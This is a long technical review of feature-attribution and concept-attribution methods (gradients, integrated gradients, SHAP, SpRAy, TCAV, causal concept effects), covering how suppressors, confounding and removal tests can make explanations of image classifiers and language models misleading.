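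Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question whether a model like this "uses" the suppressor. They point out that changing the suppressor in the real world may leave the output unchanged. If the heart beats more strongly, both electrodes pick it up and the subtraction cancels it. This is true, but the gradient already accounts for it, since increasing both inputs by $\Delta$ changes the output by $1 \cdot \Delta - 1 \cdot \Delta = 0$. The gradient gives the right answer for both the stronger heartbeat and the loose electrode, whereas the covariance score is right only for the heartbeat.

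The association criterion also excludes inputs that almost everybody would call important. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent coin tosses, each +1 or −1, and the target is their product. Neither input alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. The covariance scores are (0, 0), while the gradient of $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) is (1, 1). *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives a milder example from house prices, where longitude and latitude are of limited use separately but very informative together, because the pair specifies the location.

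Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede that looking at one input at a time misses such interactions. They propose a Shapley value that sets the other inputs by intervening on them in the world, which gives suppressors no credit but can still credit interactions. But the analyst has to know the causal structure behind the data, which is often unknown.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Even if we agreed on what a score should measure, attributions for real networks might track neither what the model uses nor what is informative. In a well-known earlier study, an attribution map for a horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark, and many people took this as evidence that such maps show what a model has learned. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested that interpretation.

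Clark and colleagues took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so the watermark was uninformative but could act as a suppressor. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starts. They applied all the networks to the same test photographs with and without the watermark, and compared the average size of the attributions in the watermark's area with the average over the whole image.

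If attributions followed informativeness, this ratio should have been highest for the networks with confounded training. If suppression mattered most, it should have been clearly higher after balanced training than after training without watermarks. If attributions followed visual salience, meaning how much something stands out in the picture, the ratio should have been high for every network whenever the watermark was there. The results for integrated gradients were as follows, with accuracy measured as the chance that a network ranks a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph as more dog-like:

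| Training images | Accuracy on balanced test images | Ratio with watermark | Ratio without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 79% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Balanced | 89% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| No watermarks | 87% | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The confounded networks had learned the shortcut, since their accuracy was 92 per cent on confounded test images and only 79 per cent on balanced ones. But their attributions barely differed from those of the balanced networks. Across the five methods that Clark and colleagues tested, the presence of the watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, while whether training had been confounded or balanced explained only 2 to 3 per cent. An edge-detection filter, which uses no model, gave a ratio of about 1.7 on the watermarked images.

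A second experiment changed the overall lightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in brighter photographs, however the networks had been trained.

The high ratio for networks trained without watermarks may be correct, since the watermark did affect their outputs. Their accuracy fell from 90 per cent on clean images to 87 per cent on balanced ones. It is harder to explain why their ratio was higher than that of the confounded networks, which depended on the watermark much more. Clark and colleagues allow that the watermark's novelty may contribute.

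The baseline probably also explains part of the result. It was zero, so integrated gradients multiplied the averaged gradient by the pixel values themselves, which a pale watermark raises. Clark and colleagues also retrained the networks with the encoding reversed, so that dark pixels had the high values. The pictures contained the same information as before, but the watermark now lowered the ratio for the confounded and balanced networks. Clark and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, which is not multiplied by the pixel values.

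The ratio also uses absolute values, so it cannot distinguish a watermark that raises the score for "dog" from one whose pixels have large effects that cancel out. The study used only one type of network, with default settings for each method. Even so, a bright watermark on an attribution map is weak evidence that a network has learned a shortcut. Comparing the network's accuracy with and without the watermark is a better test, and it revealed the shortcut in this study.

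### Two questions that users confuse

*Explainable AI needs formalization* attributes much of this confusion to the order in which researchers work. They typically invent an algorithm first, then treat its output as the definition of importance. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues want them to begin with what a particular user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data where the correct answer is known. A developer may want to find unused inputs and delete them. A physician may want to know whether a model relies on something with no biological relevance, and a regulator whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring decision. The proposal is sensible, but it weakens the case for association as a general requirement, because the developer needs to know what the model uses, and deleting $x_2$ because of its covariance score would ruin the classifier.

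The opposite mistake is to treat a description of the model as a discovery about the world. Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simulation, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, and blood glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 21 per cent if $C$ is 60 and less than 0.1 per cent if $C$ is 100, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. A good model therefore has a negative gradient for carbohydrate. This is useful to someone checking whether the model handles breakfast properly, but a patient who concluded that a big breakfast protects against diabetes would be badly mistaken.

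Finding shortcuts requires knowing both whether the model uses an input and whether that input is associated with the target. A high attribution for a watermark may mean that the model uses it as evidence of a dog, or that the model subtracts it to isolate the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues note that combining a model's weights with a separate test of each input's association with the target can distinguish these cases. An input that the model uses may be a shortcut if it is associated with the target; otherwise, it is a suppressor or matters only in combination with other inputs.

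Suppose a hiring test gives men higher marks than equally able women, and a model uses the applicant's sex to subtract the difference. The gradient for sex is nonzero, but the covariance between sex and the output is zero if ability doesn't differ between the sexes. A regulator who saw only the gradient and ordered the firm to remove sex from the inputs would put the test's bias back into the decisions.

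## Models that share an attribution for one example and behave differently

Two models can receive the same correct attribution and still respond to a change in opposite ways. Suppose two lenders score applicants by a single input $x$, their savings, on a scale where 1 is the amount that a particular applicant has. One lender's model rises steadily, and the other's rises to a peak of 1.5 and then falls:

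$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad h(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, and integrated gradients give the input a score of 1 in both. For $h$, the gradient is 3 on half of the path and −1 on the other half, so it averages 1. Completeness requires the scores to match, because the score of a single input must equal the whole change in output. But if the applicant saves a little more, so that $x = 1.1$, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $h$ falls to 0.9.

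The score of 1 correctly measures the contribution of savings in both models. The applicant can't learn from it what to do next, though people often read attributions that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that some entry requirements had no effect on the overall result. That inference fails for a model whose output rises and then returns to its starting level, because the score there is zero but the slope is not.

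### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that models with the same attribution for an example can have different answers to almost any question about their behaviour near it. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. The baseline used to define completeness can be a single point or a dataset, and for a dataset the model's average output replaces its output at the point. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and the Shapley values in SHAP have both properties.

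Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value, and has two possible answers in mind, $g_0$ and $g_1$, such as "it rises" and "it falls". The theorem assumes that:

- feature $j$ can take values outside this interval, and the baseline puts some weight on them;
- the possible models include every function that follows $g_0$ or $g_1$ inside the interval and consists of two linear pieces outside it.

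ReLU units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Ordinary neural networks built from these units can represent any piecewise linear function, so they usually meet the second condition.

Now let the user choose any rule that picks between $g_0$ and $g_1$ from the attribution alone. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that follow $g_0$, that it answers $g_0$. Its sensitivity is the same for $g_1$. The theorem is that

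$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A user who tosses a coin and ignores the model gets exactly 1.

To see why, take a model that depends only on feature $j$ and matches $g_0$ inside the interval. Outside the interval, we can raise or lower it until its average over the baseline is $g_0(x_j) - \phi$, for any number $\phi$. Completeness and linearity then require a score of $\phi$ for feature $j$ and zero for every other feature. We can do the same with $g_1$ and the same $\phi$. The two models now have identical attributions, so the rule must output $g_1$ with the same probability $p$ for both. The rule's sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$. The lenders' models are an example with $\phi = 1$.

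This worst-case result does not establish how often the attribution misleads in practice, but it can mislead often even for very simple models. One example is $ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline divided equally between −0.8 and 0.8. The score is $0.36a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ is above about 2.8, while the slope is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ is above 0.5. The signs disagree for 31 per cent of these models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate for a family of models like this one lies between 25 and 50 per cent.

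### Tests on trained networks

Training might produce better-behaved functions than these, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval, wine and the age of abalone, and three were sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset, took 20 test examples and moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction. They then checked if the attributions could predict both whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

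SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. For integrated gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally did better than a baseline of zeros, but a user could not have known this beforehand. On some tables, the plain gradient and two other local methods did much better than chance. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods were close to chance. This is a little surprising for the gradient, since a tenth of one pixel's range is a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables learn simpler functions, for which the gradient is a better guide.

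The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which uses no baseline and is not complete. The gradient at $x = 1$ is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $h$, which correctly predicts the effect of saving slightly more. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one if the change in the input is small enough. How small depends on the model, and for the rapid ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret described, the change would have to be tiny. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the similar point that users usually want to know what happens if they remove a feature, and have no easy way to check whether the model is close to linear over such a large change.

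A gradient can also be correct but useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the example of piecewise constant functions, which include decision trees. These functions have zero gradient almost everywhere, regardless of the values they output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their task precisely and then query the model repeatedly. If we want to know whether a feature affects the output, we can simply try other values of it. Suppose the output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the input, and we want to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Then $n$ random queries never raise a false alarm, and they detect the effect with probability

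$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each query has a 40 per cent chance of finding the effect, so five queries find it 92 per cent of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together. For the ten pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90 per cent. Integrated gradients need at most a few hundred steps, but do not guarantee a detection rate.

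### What an average leaves out

Averaging attributions over thousands of examples can describe a linear model as a whole, because its gradient is the same everywhere, but it can hide an input's effect in a nonlinear model. The product of two coin tosses, $f = x_1 x_2$, where each input is +1 or −1, is again an example. Flipping $x_1$ always changes the sign of the output. But the gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages zero. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give $x_1$ a score of $x_1 x_2 / 2$, which also averages zero.

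The average absolute gradient with respect to $x_1$ is 1 for the product, which shows that $x_1$ matters. But it is also 1 for the model $f = x_1$, where raising $x_1$ always raises the output. Reporting the signed and absolute averages together distinguishes these models. They are 0 and 1 for the product, 1 and 1 for $f = x_1$, and 0 and 0 for a model that ignores $x_1$. However, the two averages don't show that $x_2$ determines whether raising $x_1$ raises or lowers the product.

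Averaging attributions over images or text has a further problem, because the same position holds different content in different examples. The fifth word of one film review may be "boring" and the fifth word of another may be "the", so the average score for the fifth word does not describe any particular word. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows this for photographs of ships. The network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average of the attribution maps highlighted only the centre of the picture.

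Variation in position can affect the gradient of a single example too. For *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made images from two blocks, one above the other. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other held a meaningless square pattern. The digit was on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Standard networks classified 99.99 per cent of the images correctly, and blacking out the square pattern left almost all their predictions unchanged, but their gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was on top in every image, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

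They call this "feature leakage", because the gradient for one image also shows where the signal is in other images. For example, suppose a model has two inputs, one of which is +1 or −1 depending on the class, while the other is 0. Either input can carry the signal. The model $x_1 + x_2$ is always right. At (1, 0) its gradient is (1, 1), because the model would respond to a signal in the second input if there were one. Gradient times input gives (1, 0), which locates the signal in this example. So feature leakage is partly another case of the difference between sensitivity and contribution.

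Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on four sets of real images. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient, kept the top $k$ per cent, blacked out the rest and trained a new network on the result. They did the same with the bottom $k$ per cent and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. This difference, called DiffROAR, should be positive if large gradients mark the useful pixels.

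The DiffROAR score was positive for simple networks on photographs of house numbers, and close to zero on pictures of clothing. For standard ResNet image networks on two sets of object photographs, it was negative whenever $k$ was below 40 per cent, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Robustly trained networks, which learn to withstand small changes designed to fool them, had positive scores throughout. A new network can learn from pixels that the original network ignored, so DiffROAR is more a measure of the information in the pixels than of what the original network used. Still, these results are a good reason not to treat a gradient map from a standard network as a map of the object.

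### Grouping attribution maps to find shortcuts

Instead of averaging all the maps, we can sort them into groups of similar ones, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did in 2019 with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). They computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which measures contribution, as integrated gradients does. It starts with the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer according to what each contributed, until it reaches the pixels. SpRAy shrinks the maps, links each one to those most similar to it, and finds groups with many links inside them and few between them. A person then looks at each group and works out what its maps have in common.

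Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to an older type of image classifier, trained on a public set of 9,963 photographs. The horse photographs fell into four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on a photographer's source tag in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, and nobody had noticed it before. The tag later made attribution maps famous for exposing shortcuts, a reputation that Clark and colleagues set out to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures, which gave them better evidence than the maps alone. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

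SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that people had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. A neural network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of each photograph. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Both shortcuts are easy cases for this method, because a tag in a corner and a border at the edge each produce similar maps in many pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) retested the method under harder conditions. On handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, the maps separated neatly into a group where the network relied on colour and a group where it relied on shape. The method performed poorly when the features were more complex or when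 very few examples lacked the shortcut. It also requires someone who knows the subject well enough to recognise what a group has in common.

Pixel attribution maps make it difficult to tell whether a model uses a digit's colour or its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. Delzer and Bender recommend grouping attributions from a deeper layer of the network, where different units may respond to colour and shape. The groups can then be distinct even if the pixel maps look the same to a person.

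*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to large datasets by ranking classes by how clearly their maps separate, so that a person can inspect the most suspicious ones first. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) grouped brain scans and averaged the maps within each group. This avoids mixing different strategies. Averaging is also more meaningful for scans than for ships, because a given position in a brain scan usually shows roughly the same part of the brain.

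Averages are also useful when someone has marked the same object in every example. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied networks learning the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall. For each frame, they divided the average score of the pixels in each object (the ball, the paddle or the tunnel through the wall) by the average score of all pixels. Over six training runs, the networks came to rely more on the paddle as they learned to aim, and later on the corners, where they had learned to dig tunnels. Averaging by object works even when the object changes position between examples, but only for objects that someone thought to mark.

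### Scores for words in language models

Language models bring back all of these difficulties, and researchers have tested gradient scores on them extensively since 2025. Most studies ask whether the scores are faithful, meaning whether the high-scoring words are the ones that the model relies on. They remove the words with the highest scores, or keep only those words, and compare the effect on the output with that of removing or keeping words at random. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be words or pieces of words.)

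Integrated gradients do better than random attribution scores in some tests. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking tokens in two ways and measuring the gap between the results. A larger gap means better scores. For reading comprehension, the gap was 61.6 points with integrated gradients and 1.8 with random scores. The advantage was smaller for film reviews (11.1 against 1.5) and for recalling facts (14.6 against 8.6).

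Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, had much worse results. They tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four tasks, including judging film reviews and sorting news by topic, with 500 examples for each task. For every example they kept the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest and measured how much of the model's original confidence remained. They then did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. If the highest-scoring tokens preserve more confidence than only half of the random selections do, the explanation is no better than chance.

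Of the 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method, 18 won less than half of their comparisons with random selection. Fourteen of the 28 combinations that used gradient scores were among those 18. In these cases, gradient scores were high for words such as "a" at the start of a sentence but not for words such as "gorgeous". However, gradient scores also had the study's highest win rate, 97 per cent, with Llama 3.1 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. A user therefore can't tell whether gradient scores will work without testing them on their own model and task.

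Even then, the result depends on how the user tests them. Deleting most of a sentence leaves an unnatural fragment, so Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test, replacing the unwanted tokens with tokens from other examples. For the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" preserved 79 per cent of the model's signal under deletion and 39 per cent under replacement. In the most extreme case, one model's attention weights, another common kind of explanation, beat random tokens in 86.4 per cent of comparisons under deletion and 42.6 per cent under replacement. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that removal tests are valid only for models whose training included inputs with parts missing, which would disqualify most of these results, favourable and unfavourable. That standard is probably too strict for a comparison with random tokens,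 since both selections damage the text in the same way, but the 44-point gap shows that such a comparison doesn't remove the problem.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a different flaw in an earlier test, which kept each word with a probability equal to its score. The test kept more of the text for methods that gave every word a high score, which made those methods appear more faithful. On film reviews, it kept about 80 words on average with random scores and about 20 with gradient methods, and it rated the random scores as more faithful, at 0.13 against 0.09.

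Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. When they kept the high-scoring words, gradient methods now beat random scores on both models, by roughly 0.50 to 0.43 on one and 0.46 to 0.37 on the other. When they removed those words, gradient methods beat random scores by about 0.87 to 0.78 on one model and roughly tied with them on the other. The advantage appeared only when they kept or removed more than about half of the words, which is a weak result for methods meant to pick out the few words that matter.

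A good score on a removal test may also be weak evidence that a method explains individual predictions. *Jacobian Scopes* compared methods on six models by removing tokens and measuring the drop in the probability of the correct next word. Two of its methods compute their scores without that word, yet in most settings they matched or beat integrated gradients and gradient times input, which use it. Methods seem to score well on this test by finding tokens that matter to the model's predictions generally, whether or not those tokens explain the prediction being tested. *DMDIntel* (2026) found that on a dataset of hateful posts, removing the words chosen by integrated gradients sharply lowered a model's accuracy. The method had picked out a narrow set of openly toxic words and often missed the context that made other posts hateful.

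Different tests can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems, so they knew which sentences the answer required. One test measured how many of the required sentences received roughly their fair share of the attribution. On Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, integrated gradients scored 0.58 and a method that blanks out one sentence at a time scored 0.23. In a removal test on the same model and problems, where lower is better, integrated gradients scored 0.204 and the blanking method 0.195. The removal test favours the blanking method because both replace sentences with the same special token and measure the drop in probability. The first test also has a weakness, because it assumes that the model solved the problem the way a person would.

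Walker and Ewetz point out another reason why attribution scores for a prompt can be incomplete. A language model generates one token at a time, and its earlier tokens become part of its input. A gradient with respect to the prompt holds those earlier tokens fixed, so it misses any influence that passes through them. Suppose a model generates a subtotal from sentences 1 and 2 of a problem, then combines it with sentence 3 to get the answer. If 70 per cent of the answer's attribution goes to the subtotal and 30 per cent to sentence 3, a method that scores only the prompt will attribute the answer to sentence 3 alone.

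One remedy is to compute attributions for every sentence the model writes and multiply them along each path back to the prompt. If the subtotal depends equally on sentences 1 and 2, each gets $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, and sentence 3 keeps its 0.3. This improved every method on every removal test reported for the arithmetic problems. For integrated gradients, it raised the score on required sentences from 0.55 to 0.64 on the smallest Llama model but made no real difference on Qwen 3 8B. The calculation discards negative scores, so it can't show that a sentence counted against the answer.

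A score for each word can still be hard to interpret when the meaning lies in a phrase. In Huang and Chan's example, a hostile film review contains the phrase "very little positive", and several methods highlighted "positive" but not "very little". The score for "positive" may well be correct, because the word affects how the model processes the phrase, but someone who saw only that word highlighted would think the model had treated it as praise.

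## Coloured bars: measuring the effect of a concept across a dataset

Colour can appear anywhere in a picture, so averaging pixel attributions over many pictures can't show how much a classifier relies on it. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, measured this reliance directly by changing the colour and recording how the output changed. They generated pictures of a single red or green bar and trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Colour was irrelevant to the task, but they correlated it with orientation. In one version of the data, 60 per cent of the horizontal bars and 40 per cent of the vertical bars were red.

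Because they drew the pictures themselves, they could redraw any bar in the other colour without changing its position, width or orientation. For the network trained on the 60/40 data, this made no difference to the output on average, so the effect of colour was 0.00. But the network's outputs for the red bars in the data differed from its outputs for the green bars by 0.21.

### Two ways to compare red with green

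The first figure is the causal concept effect. For a concept $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), and a classifier $f$ applied to an image $I$, it is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the probability that the network gives to "horizontal". We make every bar red, then make every bar green, and compare the average outputs. The second figure drops the intervention and compares the bars that happen to be red with those that happen to be green:

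$$\mathrm{ConExp}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C = 0]$$

A perfect classifier that ignores colour would also get a correlational score well above zero. In a dataset of 100 horizontal and 100 vertical bars with the 60/40 mix, 60 of the 100 red bars are horizontal, so the average output for red is 0.6. Of the 100 green bars, 40 are horizontal, so the average output for green is 0.4. The difference is 0.2, almost exactly the score that Goyal and colleagues measured.

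They repeated the experiment with stronger correlations. The last column below gives the score a perfect, colour-blind classifier would get, assuming the classes are equally common and the test pictures have the same mix of colours as the training pictures.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | Causal concept effect | Correlational score | Score of a perfect colour-blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
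| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With the 99/1 split, the network relied considerably on colour, since recolouring the bars changed its output by 0.58 on average. But the correlational score of 1.00 is poor evidence of this because it mostly reflects the dataset. A network that ignored colour would still have scored 0.98.

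A strong correlation in the training data doesn't always make a network rely on the irrelevant feature. In another run, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars and 10 per cent of the vertical bars were red. Given enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour, and the causal concept effect was zero.

### Why explanations of single images mostly escape confounding

Goyal and colleagues point out that confounding is not a problem for most explanations of a single image, because the pixels of that image determine the output and the calculation uses no other images. The exceptions are methods that delete some pixels and fill them in using a model of the data, much as observational Shapley values do.

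A concept is one step further back. In the causal model that Goyal and colleagues use, concepts such as objects, lighting and background produce the image, and the image produces the output:

$$I = g(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k, \epsilon), \qquad \text{output} = f(I)$$

where $\epsilon$ stands for everything else that affects the picture. The classifier $f$ is known exactly, but the process $g$ is the whole business of how street scenes come about and end up in photographs. Their example is a dataset in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier that recognises bicycles without using cars. Its "bicycle" score is higher on average for pictures with cars, so a correlational method would name cars as a reason for the classification. Editing the cars out of the pictures would leave the score virtually unchanged.

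The correlational score is misleading because it compares different pictures, which differ in orientation as well as colour. The causal concept effect is also an average over many pictures, but it avoids this problem because each term compares a picture with an altered copy of itself.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

Most concepts are harder to edit than the colour of a drawn bar. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that uses the gradient instead of edited pictures.

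Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score. We collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run the network on both, and record the activations at one layer. We then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples. As few as 30 pictures of a concept were enough in one of the paper's tests.

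Next, we take each photograph of a zebra and compute the derivative of its raw "zebra" score along that direction. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations and $F$ is the rest of the network, this is

$$S(x) = \nabla F(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. A TCAV score near 1 means that moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score in nearly every photograph. A TCAV score near 0 means that it lowers the zebra score in nearly every photograph, and one near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

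Any set of pictures, even a random one, gives some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore learn the direction many times, typically 500, with a new set of random pictures each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a later variant that compares the scores with those of directions learned from random pictures alone. At one layer, the test rejected a direction for "dotted" even though it had a high score for zebras.

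The method also did well in a test where the right answer was known. Kim and colleagues printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. They used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how far it relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched this measure. Fifty people looked at attribution maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

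On the coloured bars, however, TCAV gave colour a score of 0.76 in the 60/40 case, where recolouring had no effect. It also gave colour a score of 1.0 for the network that had ignored colour despite a 90/10 split. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably caused these misleading scores.

### How correlation enters through the direction

Like any gradient, the gradient in TCAV does not account for correlations in the data. But the analyst takes it along a direction learned from examples, and correlations in those examples can change that direction.

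Suppose, for example, that a layer has two units. The first is the orientation $o$, which is +1 for horizontal and −1 for vertical. The second is the colour $c$ (+1 for red and −1 for green) plus noise with a variance of 1. The rest of the network outputs the first unit and discards the second, so the gradient of the output with respect to the two units is (1, 0) and colour has no effect on the output.

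Now let an analyst learn a direction for "red" from the 60/40 pictures, by fitting the colour labels to the two units with least squares. The correlation between $o$ and $c$ is 0.2. Since the second unit is noisy, orientation helps a little in guessing the colour, and the fitted direction is proportional to (0.2, 0.96). The derivative along it is proportional to

$$1 \times 0.2 + 0 \times 0.96 = 0.2$$

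This is positive for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1 even though the network ignores colour. With the 90/10 split, the correlation is 0.8 and the direction labelled "red" is proportional to (0.8, 0.36), which is mostly orientation.

The significance test does not detect this problem, because the direction leans towards orientation every time the analyst learns it. The caption experiment could not have exposed it either, because Kim and colleagues learned their caption directions from pictures with all the other pixels shuffled, which broke the link between captions and objects.

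One remedy is therefore to choose examples in which nothing else varies with the concept. If the red and green examples are all horizontal bars, orientation can't help to predict colour, so the direction becomes (0, 1) and the derivative is zero. Delzer and Bender recommend selecting examples this way, by taking them all from one class. This removes confounding with the class, but not with other concepts that vary within the class.

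*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proposes replacing the classifier's weights, which also cancel noise, with a direction based on covariance, like the score of Haufe and colleagues. This doesn't remove confounding, since the direction it gives in the two-unit example, (0.2, 1), still leans towards orientation.

Photographs of faces have many such overlaps. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that the directions for "beard" and "necktie" were similar, because both mostly occur in pictures of men. They add a penalty that pushes the directions towards right angles, and stop before the directions become poor at detecting their concepts. *ConceptBasis* (2026) gives the example of an "airplane" direction that also captures sky, and fits all the concept labels jointly to separate the two concepts. Both methods need labels for the overlapping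 concept, so a joint fit would solve the problem in the two-unit example only if the analyst had thought to label orientation.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of examples can matter. They trained a network to classify skin conditions from photographs, none of which showed the rim of a microscope lens. They then audited it with nine sets of photographs, pasting a lens onto a larger share of the melanomas in each successive set, so that the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The lens's share of the total TCAV importance stayed high across these audits and drifted up and down.

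Rane and colleagues take the lens's true importance to be zero, because the network never saw a lens in training. That may be too strict, since Clark and colleagues found that a watermark lowered the accuracy of networks that had never seen one. But the network was the same in all nine audits, so the changes in its scores came from the audit photographs. Rane and colleagues' own method assigns each concept only the variation that stronger concepts don't already explain, and it put the lens below 1 per cent every time. The method is still correlational, and they advise users to confirm its results with separate tests.

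### A share of examples is not an effect size

Another weakness of the comparison on the coloured bars is that the two numbers are on different scales. A TCAV score is the fraction of pictures in which the concept raises the raw score, regardless of the amount. If red raised the raw score by 0.001 in every picture, TCAV would be 1.0. If red raised it by 5 in 60 per cent of pictures and lowered it by 1 in the rest, TCAV would be 0.6, although the average effect would be 2,600 times as large.

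TCAV also differentiates the raw score, while the causal concept effect compares probabilities. For a two-class classifier, raising the raw score from 10 to 11 moves the probability from 0.99995 to 0.99998. A network that responded to red in this way could have a TCAV score of 1.0 and a causal concept effect of 0.00. Both numbers would be correct, and the difference would not be due to confounding.

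The value that means "no effect" is also different: 0 for the causal concept effect and 0.5 for TCAV. A TCAV score of 0.76 is therefore less extreme than it looks, and Rane and colleagues rescale the score as $|s - 0.5|/0.5$, which turns 0.76 into 0.52. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that the score is discontinuous where the derivative is zero. A derivative of exactly zero does not count as positive, so a network whose output did not depend on the concept at all would score 0, the same as one in which the concept always lowered the output. This may be why Goyal and colleagues report a TCAV score of zero when the colours were evenly balanced.

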